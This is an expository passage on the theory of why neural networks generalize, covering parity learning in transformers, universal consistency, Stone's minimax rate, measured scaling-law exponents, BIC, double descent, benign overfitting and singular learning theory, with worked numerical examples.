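Several proofs show that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that for every Turing machine there exists a transformer that imitates it. A Turing machine may run for any number of steps on an unlimited tape, while a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each word fragment it writes. The proofs therefore let the transformer write as many intermediate fragments as it needs, and they assume numerical precision that is unlimited or grows with the length of the text. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, cite work in which the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on the length of this chain. Real models have finite precision and a finite context, but people call a laptop a general-purpose computer even though its memory is finite too. The larger gap is again that a suitable transformer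 can exist without training finding it.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) studies the gap between what transformers can represent and what training finds, for the parity of all n bits in a string. Earlier researchers had built a transformer by hand that computes parity, but found that training did not reach such a solution. Trained transformers have trouble with parity, and those that learn it on short strings fail on longer ones. Older recurrent networks easily learn it and generalize to longer strings.

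Hahn and Rofin explain transformers' difficulty in learning parity by its average sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that would change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For strings of 100 bits, it is 100 for parity, about 8 for which bit value is in the majority, and 1 for the value of the first bit. Transformers learn the last two well. An attention layer takes weighted averages over all positions, so changing one of n bits typically moves the result by only about 1/n. Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, can magnify this difference, but it also magnifies small errors in the weights, and longer strings need more magnification.

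If a sufficiently wide transformer computes parity, then any random change to its weights, however small, provably causes a mean squared error close to 1 or higher once the strings are long enough. Always answering 0, when the right answer is +1 or −1, also gives a squared error of 1. Training would have to reach the solution exactly for the transformer to work at every length.

In Hahn and Rofin's theorem, the string length goes to infinity before the change in the weights goes to zero. This order matters because a small enough change is harmless at any fixed length. They acknowledge that the theorem is asymptotic and that it concerns the shape of the loss, not the path that training takes. But their measurements show the same pattern at lengths from 4 to 30. The effect of small random changes to the weights grew steadily with length for parity, while for majority and the first bit it was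 orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. Some runs did learn parity at length 25, and their sensitivity to weight changes jumped when the loss fell to zero.

### Supervising the intermediate steps

Parity becomes easy if the model writes down a running result, because each new value depends only on the previous one and one more bit. Hahn and Rofin found that with such a scratchpad, sensitivity to weight changes increased little even at lengths of around 300.

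Kim and Suzuki proved that intermediate steps also help when the subset is secret. They arrange the k secret bits in a tree, with the parities of pairs at the bottom, then the parities of pairs of those, and so on up to the answer. During training, the model receives the correct value of every intermediate parity and sees the correct earlier values while it learns the next one. A one-layer transformer then learns any such parity in a single gradient step, from somewhat more than d² examples. They also proved that without the intermediate values, and with a training set that grows exponentially with d, no polynomial number of steps is enough for methods whose gradients may contain tiny, unfavourable errors.

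The experiment used 64-bit inputs, with 32 of the bits secret, and 100,000 training examples. A model trained only on final answers did no better than chance, while the fully supervised one solved the task. A third model had the intermediate values as targets but had to build on its own earlier outputs. It improved on the early steps but never on the final answer, because its errors accumulated. Adding a filter fixed this by blanking out later steps until the earlier ones worked.

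The supervision reveals most of the information about which bits determine the answer. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 bits out of 64, but each value at the bottom of the tree is the parity of one pair, and there are only 2,016 possible pairs. The architecture also has the parity of two bits built in, so the model only has to learn which bits to combine. The result applies when someone already knows the right steps and can label them.

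*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) derives a bound on test error that shows the same contrast. For the parity of T bits, the bound grows linearly with T if the transformer writes out intermediate steps, and exponentially if it doesn't. The derivation starts from a hand-built transformer and assumes that training finds a solution that fits the data, has weights no larger overall than the hand-built one's, and is no more sensitive to small changes in them. This assumes much of the third claim instead of proving it, although the solutions in the paper's experiments improved on the hand-built one by a factor of roughly a hundred in both weight size and sensitivity.

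The constants in the bound are also a problem. For a sum of ten two-bit parities on 20-bit inputs, the fully proven bound becomes informative only at about two billion training examples, even though only 1,048,576 different inputs exist. When Lintilhac and Shaikh measured one term of the bound instead of proving a limit on it, the bound became informative with 8,192 examples.

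## Consistency theorems and the curse of dimensionality

Even if training found the best-fitting weights, a network would still have only a finite number of examples to learn from. The classical guarantee is consistency, which means that a method's error approaches the lowest possible error as the number of examples n goes to infinity. The lowest possible error may be above zero. If chance flips a tenth of the labels, even someone who knew the exact distribution of the data would be wrong 10 percent of the time. A method is universally consistent if it is consistent for every probability distribution of inputs and labels, however irregular.

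### Nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour method stores all the examples. For a new input, it finds the k closest stored inputs and takes a majority vote of their labels, or an average if the labels are numbers. Stone's *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* (1977) showed when weighted averages of this sort are consistent, and constructed nearest-neighbour weights that meet the conditions. This was the first proof that a universally consistent method exists. *On the strong universal consistency of nearest neighbor regression function estimates* (1994) restates the requirements on k, which are that k goes to infinity and k/n goes to zero as the number of examples n grows. Taking k = √n satisfies both. With a million examples, the method then uses 1,000 neighbours for each prediction, or 0.1 percent of the data.

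A growing k averages out label noise. With k = 1 and a tenth of the labels flipped at random, the method is wrong 18 percent of the time however much data it has, because it errs when exactly one of the two labels, the neighbour's or the new point's, is flipped (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). A shrinking k/n keeps the k neighbours within an ever smaller region around the new point.

"Every distribution" includes some that look unlearnable. Suppose that half of the inputs are random points between 0 and 1, which are practically always irrational, and that the other half are fractions from an endless list, the first with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8, and so on. The label says whether the input is a fraction. A single nearest neighbour is enough to predict it, even though fractions lie arbitrarily close to every point. A million examples contain about 500,000 irrational points but only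 about 20 different fractions, because the common ones keep repeating. If the next input is a fraction, it has almost certainly appeared among the examples. If it is irrational, its nearest neighbour is one of the 20 fractions only about 0.004 percent of the time.

### Networks

Halbert White, a co-author of the 1989 approximation theorem, proved in 1990 that networks with one hidden layer can also learn arbitrary functions from noisy examples if the number of neurons grows slowly enough with the amount of data. In *Strong Universal Consistency of Neural-Network Classifiers* (1993), Farago and Lugosi proved universal consistency for classifiers that have one hidden layer with a suitable number of neurons and are trained to minimize errors on the examples. They also showed that under certain smoothness conditions the exponent in the convergence rate doesn't depend on the number of inputs.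 Barron had proved a similar result for the rate at which networks approximate functions.

The assumption that training finds the best weights is strong, because finding them is NP-complete even for three neurons. Farago and Lugosi present an algorithm that finds them in polynomial time when the numbers of neurons and inputs are fixed, but their consistency theorem needs the number of neurons to grow. A later paper, *Universal consistency and minimax optimal rates of neural network classifiers*, reports a sequence of deep, wide networks that is computationally feasible and consistent for every distribution.

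### Arbitrarily slow convergence

None of these theorems gives a convergence rate that holds for every distribution, and none could. Devroye proved this in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error* (1982). For any classification method, any lowest possible error R* strictly between 0 and 1/2, and any sequence of positive numbers aₙ that goes to zero, however slowly, there is a single distribution with lowest possible error R* for which the method's error exceeds R* + aₙ at infinitely many sample sizes n.

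The following example, with R* = 0 for simplicity, shows how this can happen. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, and the label of each number is fixed by one toss of a fair coin. A block of 10³⁰ equally likely numbers has 10 percent of the probability, a block of 10³⁰⁰ has 1 percent, a block of 10³⁰⁰⁰ has 0.1 percent, and so on. The remaining 89 percent falls on a single number. After a trillion examples, nearly every number in the blocks is still new, so any method can only guess its label, and the error averaged over the coin tosses is about 5.6 percent. It stays there until n approaches 10³⁰, then drops to about 0.6 percent and stays there until n approaches 10³⁰⁰. The error converges to zero, but making the blocks longer can slow the convergence as much as one likes.

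Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996) conclude in *Slow Rates of Convergence* that no classification rule approaches the lowest possible error at a specified rate for all distributions. Consistency therefore cannot be used to rank methods, since nearest neighbours and suitably trained networks are both consistent and neither has a universal rate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, nearest neighbours that compare raw pixels classify fewer than half of the pictures correctly, while good networks classify more than 95 percent correctly.

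### Stone's rate

Rates become possible once a theorem restricts the functions to learn. In 1982 Charles Stone found the best rate for smooth functions, which *Rates of convergence for nearest neighbor estimators with the smoother regression function* (2011) gives as

n^(−2s/(2s+d))

Here d is the number of input variables and s is the smoothness, roughly the number of bounded derivatives, so Lipschitz functions have s = 1. The error is the squared distance from the true function, averaged over inputs, so it excludes the unpredictable noise in the labels. The rate is minimax, which means it describes the method with the smallest error on its worst function. That worst function may change with n, whereas in the slow-rate theorem one distribution stays bad as n grows, a difference that Devroye and Lugosi (1995) point out.

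For s = 1, a simple method shows where the formula comes from. It divides the input space into cubes of side h and predicts the average label in each cube. The function varies by about h within a cube, which adds a squared error of about h². Each cube contains about n·h^d examples, so noise in the average adds about 1/(n·h^d). Larger cubes increase the first error and reduce the second. The two are equal when h = n^(−1/(2+d)), and both are then about n^(−2/(2+d)). No method can improve on this rate in the worst case, because the true function may have a small tent in every cube, pointing up or down at random, and with too few examples per cube the noise hides which way each tent points.

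For the small photographs, d = 3,072, and with s = 1 the exponent is 2/3,074, or 1/1,537. Halving the error then takes 2¹⁵³⁷, or about 10⁴⁶³, times as much data. With 20 inputs the exponent is 1/11, and halving the error takes 2,048 times as much data.

Nearest neighbours achieve this rate for s up to 1, as long as d is larger than 2s. Averages over cubes and kernel averages, which give closer examples more weight, also achieve it for s up to 1. For smoother functions, averages over cubes miss the optimal rate when s is above 1, and kernel averages miss it when s is above 1.5. *The Theory and Practice of Highly Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2026) proves that two refinements of nearest neighbours are also optimal up to s = 1, and its experiments suggest that one of them stays optimal beyond that.

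For Lipschitz functions, no network can improve on the worst-case error of nearest neighbours by more than a constant factor. The large advantage of networks on photographs must therefore come from doing better on the functions that occur in practice.

### Measured learning curves

As networks train on more data, their error often follows a power law, n^(−β), with an exponent β far larger than 1/1,537. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues reported an exponent of about 0.07 for word-level language models and about 0.31 for classifying ImageNet photographs. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found 0.095 for language models in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted 0.28 in 2022. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written short stories, and on Wikipedia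 articles, and obtained curves consistent with exponents of 0.185 and 0.141.

| Source | Exponent | What falls at this rate | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone's rate, s = 1, d = 3,072 | 0.00065 | Squared error above the noise | 10⁴⁶³ times |
| Stone's rate, s = 1, d = 20 | 0.091 | Squared error above the noise | 2,048 times |
| Hestness, language | 0.07 | Total loss | 20,000 times |
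| Hestness, photographs | 0.31 | Total error | 9 times |
| Kaplan, language | 0.095 | Total loss | 1,500 times |
| Hoffmann, language | 0.28 | Loss above a fitted floor | 12 times |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, stories | 0.185 | Loss above a floor in the theory, total loss in the plots | 42 times |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, Wikipedia | 0.141 | The same | 140 times |

The third column matters a great deal. No model can predict every next word, so the loss has a floor, and only the part above it (the reducible loss) can go to zero. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a floor of 1.69. For a very large model their formula is

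loss = 1.69 + 410.7/n^0.28

where n counts tokens, the words or word fragments that the model reads. Between 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, this total falls from 2.93 to 2.34. Someone who fitted a power law without a floor to those two values would report an exponent of 0.098, almost exactly Kaplan's figure. Between 100 billion and a trillion tokens, the same person would get 0.036. The two studies used different text and tokens, so the close match is partly luck, but the gap between 0.095 and 0.28 needn't mean that the later networks learned from data any more efficiently.

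The exponent is also sensitive to details of the fit. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's data in 2024, they got an exponent of 0.37 and a floor of 1.82.

Stone's formula would give an exponent of 0.31 at d = 3,072 if the function had about 690 bounded derivatives. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, calls it implausible that smoothness grows in proportion to the dimension. Symmetry doesn't close the gap either. Favero cites a proof that building in a symmetry, such as the fact that a cat shifted by a few pixels is still a cat, reduces the required data by at most a factor equal to the number of transformations. A 32 by 32 picture has 1,024 possible shifts if pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other, so the data requirement falls from 10⁴⁶³ to 10⁴⁶⁰.

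### Low-dimensional data

A grid of random pixels almost always looks like static. Photographs may lie near a curved surface of much lower dimension in the space of all pixel grids, as a crumpled sheet of paper is two-dimensional in a three-dimensional room. That surface's dimension is called the intrinsic dimension of the data. One can estimate it by counting neighbours, because doubling the radius around a point on a D-dimensional surface takes in about 2^D times as many points. In 2021, Phillip Pope and colleagues did this for several image collections and estimated an intrinsic dimension between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, where each picture has about 150,000 numbers. They also found that networks learn data of lower intrinsic dimension more easily.

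If the intrinsic dimension replaces d in Stone's formula, halving the error with s = 1 takes between 16,000 and 6 million times as much data. That is far less than 10⁴⁶³, but Hestness measured a factor of nine. Assuming six to ten bounded derivatives instead of one would close the rest of the gap. Part of the gap may also come from comparing different errors. Stone's rate applies to the error in estimating a function, but a classifier can give the right answer even when its estimate is off, such as when it puts the probability of "cat" at 60 percent instead of 90.

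Low dimension and moderate smoothness could therefore explain the exponent, but they less easily explain the ranking of methods. Favero points out that kernel methods that compare inputs only by their distance can exploit both properties, yet often do much worse than deep networks on real tasks. Nearest neighbours also benefit from low intrinsic dimension, but they do poorly on CIFAR-10.

In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan applied the same idea to the size of the network. They assumed that a network with N weights divides a surface of dimension D into about N regions, each about N^(−1/D) wide. A linear approximation within a region is off by about the square of that width, so the squared error falls as N^(−4/D). The formula held in artificial tasks whose dimension they could adjust. For language models, Kaplan's exponent for model size is 0.076, which would mean a dimension of about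 53. But they measured dimension in the hidden layers of trained networks, so the measurement partly reflects what the network has learned. A network that has learned to ignore irrelevant variation will have a low dimension there, whatever the dimension of the raw data.

### Compositional targets

The function to be learned may itself have structure. Favero gives the example

f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = g(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄))

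which has four inputs but consists of functions of two. Hrushikesh Mhaskar, Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio showed that deep networks can represent such functions with exponentially fewer weights than shallow ones. In 2020 Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved a matching result about data: for networks that fit the examples nearly as well as possible, the rate depends on the number of inputs of each component function, instead of on d. If each component is Lipschitz and has two inputs, the exponent is 2/(2 + 2), or 1/2, apart from logarithmic factors. A tree of such functions with twelve levels can combine all 3,072 numbers of a small photograph, and halving the error takes only about four times as much data.

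Compositional structure removes the curse of dimensionality from the exponent, but this result assumes that training succeeds. Parity has such structure, since it is a tree of two-input functions, but gradient descent fails on it even when the examples determine the answer. Favero makes the same point about hierarchical tasks in general. Compositional structure explains why the data contain enough information, but not why gradient descent can extract it.

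### Hierarchical data

One candidate is that the intermediate parts correlate with the answer, as they do in the staircase functions but not in parity. Francesco Cagnetta and coworkers built a model of this in 2024 called the random hierarchy model. A class label expands into a few symbols, each symbol expands into a few more, and so on for several levels. Every symbol has several equivalent expansions, like synonyms. Since synonyms correlate with the class label in the same way, a network can group them once these correlations exceed the sampling noise. It can then group symbols one level up in the same way.

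Deep networks needed roughly as many examples as the number of classes times m^L, where m is the number of synonymous expansions of each symbol and L is the number of levels. With ten classes, ten levels and four ways to expand each symbol into a pair, inputs are 1,024 symbols long and the networks need about 10 million examples, even though each class has about 10⁶¹⁶ different inputs. If more levels are added to this example, the number of examples needed grows only as the square of the input length.

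Favero compares this with infinitely wide convolutional networks (image networks that process small patches) whose features stay fixed during training. When the target is a sum of functions of small patches, the exponent depends on the patch size and not on the image size, so locality alone can avoid the curse of dimensionality. When the target depends on the entire input, the amount of data needed again grows exponentially, even if a network of the same design generated the target. The ability to learn new features therefore seems to matter for long-range structure.

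Real photographs and sentences don't follow the random hierarchy model's rules exactly, and a model with adjustable numbers of synonyms and levels can produce many different exponents. A stronger test is to predict an exponent from real data.

### Predicting the exponent for text

Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems. Cagnetta and colleagues attempt this for text in their 2026 paper, whose central argument has three steps.

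1. Words far apart are less strongly related than neighbouring ones. The strongest correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−b). (The paper calls this exponent β.)
2. A correlation estimated from P training tokens has a sampling error of about 1/√P. The model can only use correlations larger than this, so its useful context reaches back about P^(1/(2b)) tokens.
3. A longer context makes the next token easier to predict. With n tokens of context, the lowest achievable loss is above its final floor by an amount that falls as n^(−γ).

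Together these imply that the reducible loss falls as P^(−γ/(2b)). For the short stories, b = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, so ten times as much text extends the useful context by a factor of 3.7, which lowers the reducible loss by 35 percent. The predicted exponent is 0.185 ± 0.013 for the stories and 0.141 ± 0.025 for Wikipedia. The confidence intervals for the measured exponents overlapped with these ranges when the fits used up to 10 of the first 12 points of the learning curve for the stories, and all 8 points for Wikipedia. The theory also predicts how to rescale the loss curves for different context lengths so that they fall on a single curve, and the rescaled curves approximately do.

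The prediction has no adjustable parameters, but it depends partly on trained networks. Measuring γ by counting word sequences is impractical, because 50,000 possible tokens allow about 10⁴⁷ sequences of length ten. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore estimated γ from the losses of the networks they trained on the most data. Several other network designs gave consistent curves, which suggests that γ describes the text. However, Cagnetta and colleagues fitted γ to the losses without subtracting a floor. If the floor is well above zero, both γ and the measured slope will change at larger scales, as in the calculation with Hoffmann's formula.

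The tests covered useful contexts of a few tens of tokens, whereas large commercial models have contexts of more than 100,000. The argument also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever lies within its useful context. Measurements for contexts of up to 12 tokens supported this assumption for transformers. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks, kernel methods and simple counting, which would suffer from the curse of dimensionality as the context grows. If they are right, the exponent depends on both the text and the class of network.

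### The assumption that fails

Stone's theorem assumes that inputs fill all d dimensions and that the target can be any function with s bounded derivatives. Photographs violate both assumptions. Violating the first helps nearest neighbours and networks alike, while violating the second favours deep networks. Labels depend on pixels in a way that is very unlike a random pattern of tents, because small patches carry information on their own and combine into larger parts. The theorem doesn't literally apply to text, since one can't take derivatives with respect to words, but the next word is likewise far from an arbitrary function of the words before it. No one has yet shown that photographs satisfy the exact conditions of a theorem that guarantees efficient learning by gradient descent. Showing this would require conditions that can be checked on the images themselves, as Cagnetta and colleagues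 could check the decay of correlations by counting pairs of tokens.

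## Statistical theory for models with fewer parameters than data

Stone's rate depends on the class of functions a method may have to learn. Classical statistics also restricts the size of the model. The number of parameters should grow with the number of observations, but more slowly.

A model with few parameters may be unable to represent the target, and statisticians call the resulting error bias. A model with many parameters can fit chance patterns in the sample, which causes an error called variance. In linear regression with p parameters and n examples, label noise of variance σ² adds about σ²p/n to the squared error on new examples when p is much smaller than n. With 1,000 examples, ten parameters add 1 percent of the noise variance and a hundred add roughly 10 percent.

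In 1994, Barron applied this reasoning to networks with one hidden layer. For N neurons, d inputs and a target from his class, his bound on the squared error has the form

C²/N + (N·d/n) log n

up to constants. The first term is the approximation error, and the second is the cost of estimating roughly N·d weights from n examples. For 50,000 small photographs (d = 3,072), with the constants set to 1, the best width is 1.2 neurons if C = 1. If C = √d, it is 68 neurons, but the bound on the squared error is then about 90, which is useless for labels between 0 and 1.

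### Where the condition enters the proofs

Farago and Lugosi split the error above the lowest possible into two parts. The first is the gap between the best network of width W and the best possible classifier, which universal approximation removes as W goes to infinity. The second is the gap between the network that fits the examples best and the best network of that width. To control it, they need training error to be close to true error for all networks of width W at once. Wider networks can produce more labelings of the same n examples, so this closeness requires

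W log(n)/n → 0

White's 1990 proof has a similar condition and also caps the size of the weights.

The condition can't rule out a single network, because the same network belongs to many sequences. For example, a network with W = 10,000 neurons and n = 50,000 training examples belongs to a sequence with W = n/5, which violates the condition, and also, approximately, to one with W = 45√n, which satisfies it.

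The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In 1996 Peter Bartlett proved a bound on the error of networks that depends on the size of the weights instead of their number. *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Ko and Huo, 2024) proves universal consistency for a rule based on networks wide enough to fit every training label. The rule minimizes the training loss, so the proof doesn't show that gradient descent finds the same networks.

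### The Bayesian information criterion

Gideon Schwarz derived the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) in 1978 to compare models of different sizes. It gives a model with k parameters the score

log-likelihood − (k/2) log n

where the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model assigns to the observed labels. The penalty comes from averaging the likelihood over all parameter values instead of taking only the best ones. As n grows, the likelihood becomes a peak whose width shrinks as 1/√n in each direction. The peak then fills a fraction of parameter space of order n^(−k/2), and the logarithm of that is −(k/2) log n.

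For a network with 10 million parameters and 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) imposes a penalty of 5 million × log 50,000, or about 54 million nats (units of the natural logarithm). Guessing gives every label a probability of 1/10, for a log-likelihood of −50,000 × log 10, or about −115,000. A perfect fit has a log-likelihood of zero, so no network can gain more than about 115,000 nats over guessing. BIC therefore ranks guessing above networks of this size that classify more than 95 percent of new photographs correctly.

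The Bayesian information criterion rejects every model with more than about 21,000 parameters on these data, including a plain linear classifier, which has 30,730. Even with a perfect fit, the network would need about 38 million photographs to pass. The Akaike information criterion has a smaller penalty, k, the number of parameters, but for the network this is still 10 million nats.

The derivation assumes that the peak narrows in every direction. Formally, the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the parameters affect the predicted probabilities, must be non-degenerate. This means that moving the parameters in any direction must change the predictions.

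Neural networks violate the assumption that only one set of parameters produces a given function. If we double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, the network's output stays the same. If the outgoing weights are zero, the incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. *Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators* (2019) cites this lack of unique parameters as the reason standard parametric theory is hard to apply to neural networks.

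The sample is also too small for the approximation. The network predicts nine free probabilities for each of the 50,000 photographs, or 450,000 in total. At any setting of its 10 million weights, there are therefore at least 9.55 million independent directions in which the weights can move without changing any of these probabilities to first order. Even a model with non-degenerate Fisher information would have this problem whenever the number of parameters k is much larger than the number of predictions.

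### Double descent

A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, including the noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues measured test error as they increased model size past the point where interpolation becomes possible. The error first fell and then rose, as the classical theory predicts. It peaked near that point and then fell again, often below its earlier minimum. They called this curve double descent.

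Linear regression shows why. Suppose the p inputs are independent, follow a bell curve and have equal variance. When p exceeds n, infinitely many solutions fit the data, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The noise then adds an expected squared error of

σ²p/(n − p − 1) for p < n − 1, and σ²n/(p − n − 1) for p > n + 1

| Parameters, with 100 examples | Error from noise, in units of σ² |
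|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

When the number of parameters p is close to the number of training examples n, the model can only just fit the noise, and doing so requires large coefficients whose effects cancel on the training examples but not on new ones. With many more parameters, the model can fit the same data using many small coefficients.

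The division of error into bias and variance is an algebraic identity, so no experiment can contradict it. It was a mistake, however, to assume that variance always grows with the number of parameters. Double descent contradicts that assumption, though a commenter on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* writes that it contradicts the bias-variance tradeoff.

Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same peak in test error in deep image networks and transformers in 2019, most clearly when some training labels were wrong. More training examples move the peak to larger models, so at some model sizes quadrupling the data increased the test error.

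However, the table leaves out the signal. With equal variances, the smallest solution recovers on average only a fraction n/p of the true coefficients. At p = 10,000 this fraction is 1 percent, so the model learns almost nothing even though the noise does little harm.

### When interpolation is harmless

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when a linear model can interpolate noisy labels and still predict almost as well as possible. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, scaled so that λ₁ = 1. Two measures describe how many directions remain after the first k:

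r_k = (λ_(k+1) + λ_(k+2) + …) / λ_(k+1)

R_k = (λ_(k+1) + λ_(k+2) + …)² / (λ_(k+1)² + λ_(k+2)² + …)

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least b·n, where b is a constant. The noise then adds a squared error of order

σ² (k*/n + n/R_k*)

Interpolation is harmless if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_k* all go to zero. This requires far fewer strong directions than examples and far more weak directions than examples, but the weak ones must have little total variance.

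Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and the data vary along ten directions with variance 1 and a million with variance 0.00001. Then r₀/n is 0.02, k* is 10 (unless b is above 1,000), and R_k* is a million. The noise adds (0.01 + 0.001)σ², or 1.1 percent of σ², up to a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify.

The model stores the noise in the million weak directions. These directions give each training example a nearly unique signature, and a new example's signature typically overlaps with each stored one by only 0.1 percent. The new example's prediction therefore includes a thousand memorized errors, each multiplied by about 0.001. Their signs are random, so they add up to a squared error of 0.001σ². The strong directions carry the signal, which the model shrinks by only about 1 percent.

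Harmless interpolation is rare if the data distribution stays fixed as the number of examples grows. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, among variances of the form k^(−α) log^(−β)(k + 1), it occurs only when α = 1 and β > 1. It is much more common if the dimension is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

They also write that the theorem doesn't directly apply to deep networks, even very wide ones that behave almost linearly, because it assumes that the inputs are combinations of independent components. The details of the distribution can matter. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that results for the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients can differ sharply between Gaussian and non-Gaussian data.

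### Most trained networks lie in between

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify methods by their error as the number of training examples, n, goes to infinity. The error of a benign method approaches the lowest possible value, and that of a catastrophic method approaches the error of random guessing in classification or infinity in regression. A tempered method levels off in between. Classification by the single nearest neighbour is tempered. When a tenth of the labels are flipped, its error stays at 18 percent, although 10 percent is possible.

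For kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs, the outcome can be derived from the kernel's eigenvalues, which take the place of the variances λ. If the eigenvalues fall as i^(−α) with α above 1, the squared error of an interpolating method approaches ασ², where σ² is the noise variance and the lowest error possible. For the common Laplace kernel, α is 1 + 1/d, where d is the number of input dimensions, so with ten dimensions the excess error is 10 percent of the noise variance. The smoother Gaussian kernel has eigenvalues that fall faster than any power, and interpolation with it is catastrophic. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics, but simulations agreed with it.

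Mallinar and colleagues then trained image networks until they interpolated a set of labels, some of which had been randomly flipped. Even as the training sets grew, each extra percentage point of flipped labels added about one point of error on correctly labelled test images. Simple networks even failed to learn a constant function when a few labels were wrong. Networks whose training was stopped early came close to the lowest possible error despite the noise.

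The findings of Mallinar and colleagues don't contradict those of Bartlett and colleagues, whose typical example of harmless interpolation has a dimension that grows faster than the amount of data. Mallinar and colleagues kept the dimension fixed, which better describes collecting more photographs of the same size. Their findings are also compatible with Ko and Huo's, because gradient descent may not find the consistent networks that Ko and Huo studied. The experiments used data sets of moderate size, so the claim about infinite n is an extrapolation, but they show that interpolation is not automatically harmless.

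### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models with degenerate Fisher information. It replaces the BIC penalty (k/2) log n with λ log n, plus smaller terms, where λ is called the learning coefficient. This coefficient is defined by the volume of parameter values whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, that volume falls as ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. In a regular model λ is k/2, and in a singular model it can be much smaller.

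If a model outputs the product of two weights, a and b, and the correct output is zero, its squared error is a²b². This error is below 0.0001 on 5.6 percent of the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. For a²+b², which has a single regular minimum, the figure is only 0.008 percent. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for the product and 1 for the sum of squares.

For the photograph classifier to beat guessing, λ would have to be below about 10,600, compared with k/2 = 5 million. Such a small λ is possible under the theory, so a large parameter count no longer implies that the model generalizes badly. This does not establish that λ is that small in real networks.

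The formula still assumes large n. In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a critic objects that this is the opposite of the overparameterized case, in which parameters outnumber examples. The critic guesses that networks usually start to generalize correctly before the theory's leading terms outweigh the terms it drops. Another objection is that the weight settings that implement a given function may be widely scattered, while the learning coefficient describes the region around one of them.

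A defender replies that the theory doesn't require enormous n. Its main claim is that the geometry of the expected loss governs learning from finite data, and Watanabe's textbooks contain many examples at ordinary sample sizes. Scientists routinely drop the smaller terms of an expansion, and the defender thinks only experiments can show where the result is valid. The critic answers that one can also check this by estimating the dropped terms or solving special cases, and doubts that current estimates of the learning coefficient are accurate.

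The critic's worry is serious for very wide networks. If the dropped terms differed between two solutions by 0.01 nats per weight, the total difference for 10 million weights would be 100,000 nats, almost the entire possible gain over guessing. Differences that large may not occur, since much of what the expansion drops could cancel between solutions. The textbook examples can't show whether this happens in very wide networks, because they concern far smaller models. Both sides also accept that the theory describes Bayesian learning, which averages over all weights, and that its connection to gradient descent is unproven.

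### Tokens per parameter

Large language models usually have more training tokens than parameters. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of training computation. Many developers have since used well over 20, because smaller models take less computation to run.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
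|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 15 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use only some of their weights for each token. If we count only those weights, DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 400 tokens per weight and Kimi K2 on about 480. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish these numbers.

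When a model is trained on most of its text only once, it doesn't interpolate that text, and its training loss is close to its loss on new text. Theories of harmless interpolation therefore don't explain why this stage of training works.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) favors Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, over uniform guessing among its 32,000 possible tokens. Chinchilla improves the log-likelihood of its training text by about 12 trillion nats, while BIC's penalty for its parameters is about 1 trillion. But BIC still selects the wrong size. Under Hoffmann's fitted loss formula, it would select a model with about 6 billion parameters for the same text, although the 70-billion-parameter model's loss is about 0.1 nats per token lower.

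Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a small set of examples, reverses the ratio of parameters to data. A model with 8 billion parameters that trains on 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each has 1,600 parameters per token. It can memorize the examples, including any mistakes in them, so early stopping may matter again.

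## Generalization bounds larger than any possible error

Consistency theorems and the Bayesian information criterion describe what happens when the number of examples is large. Statistical learning theory also has guarantees, with explicit constants, that hold for any number of examples n. One such guarantee is a generalization bound, an upper limit on the generalization gap that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, over the random draw of the training set.

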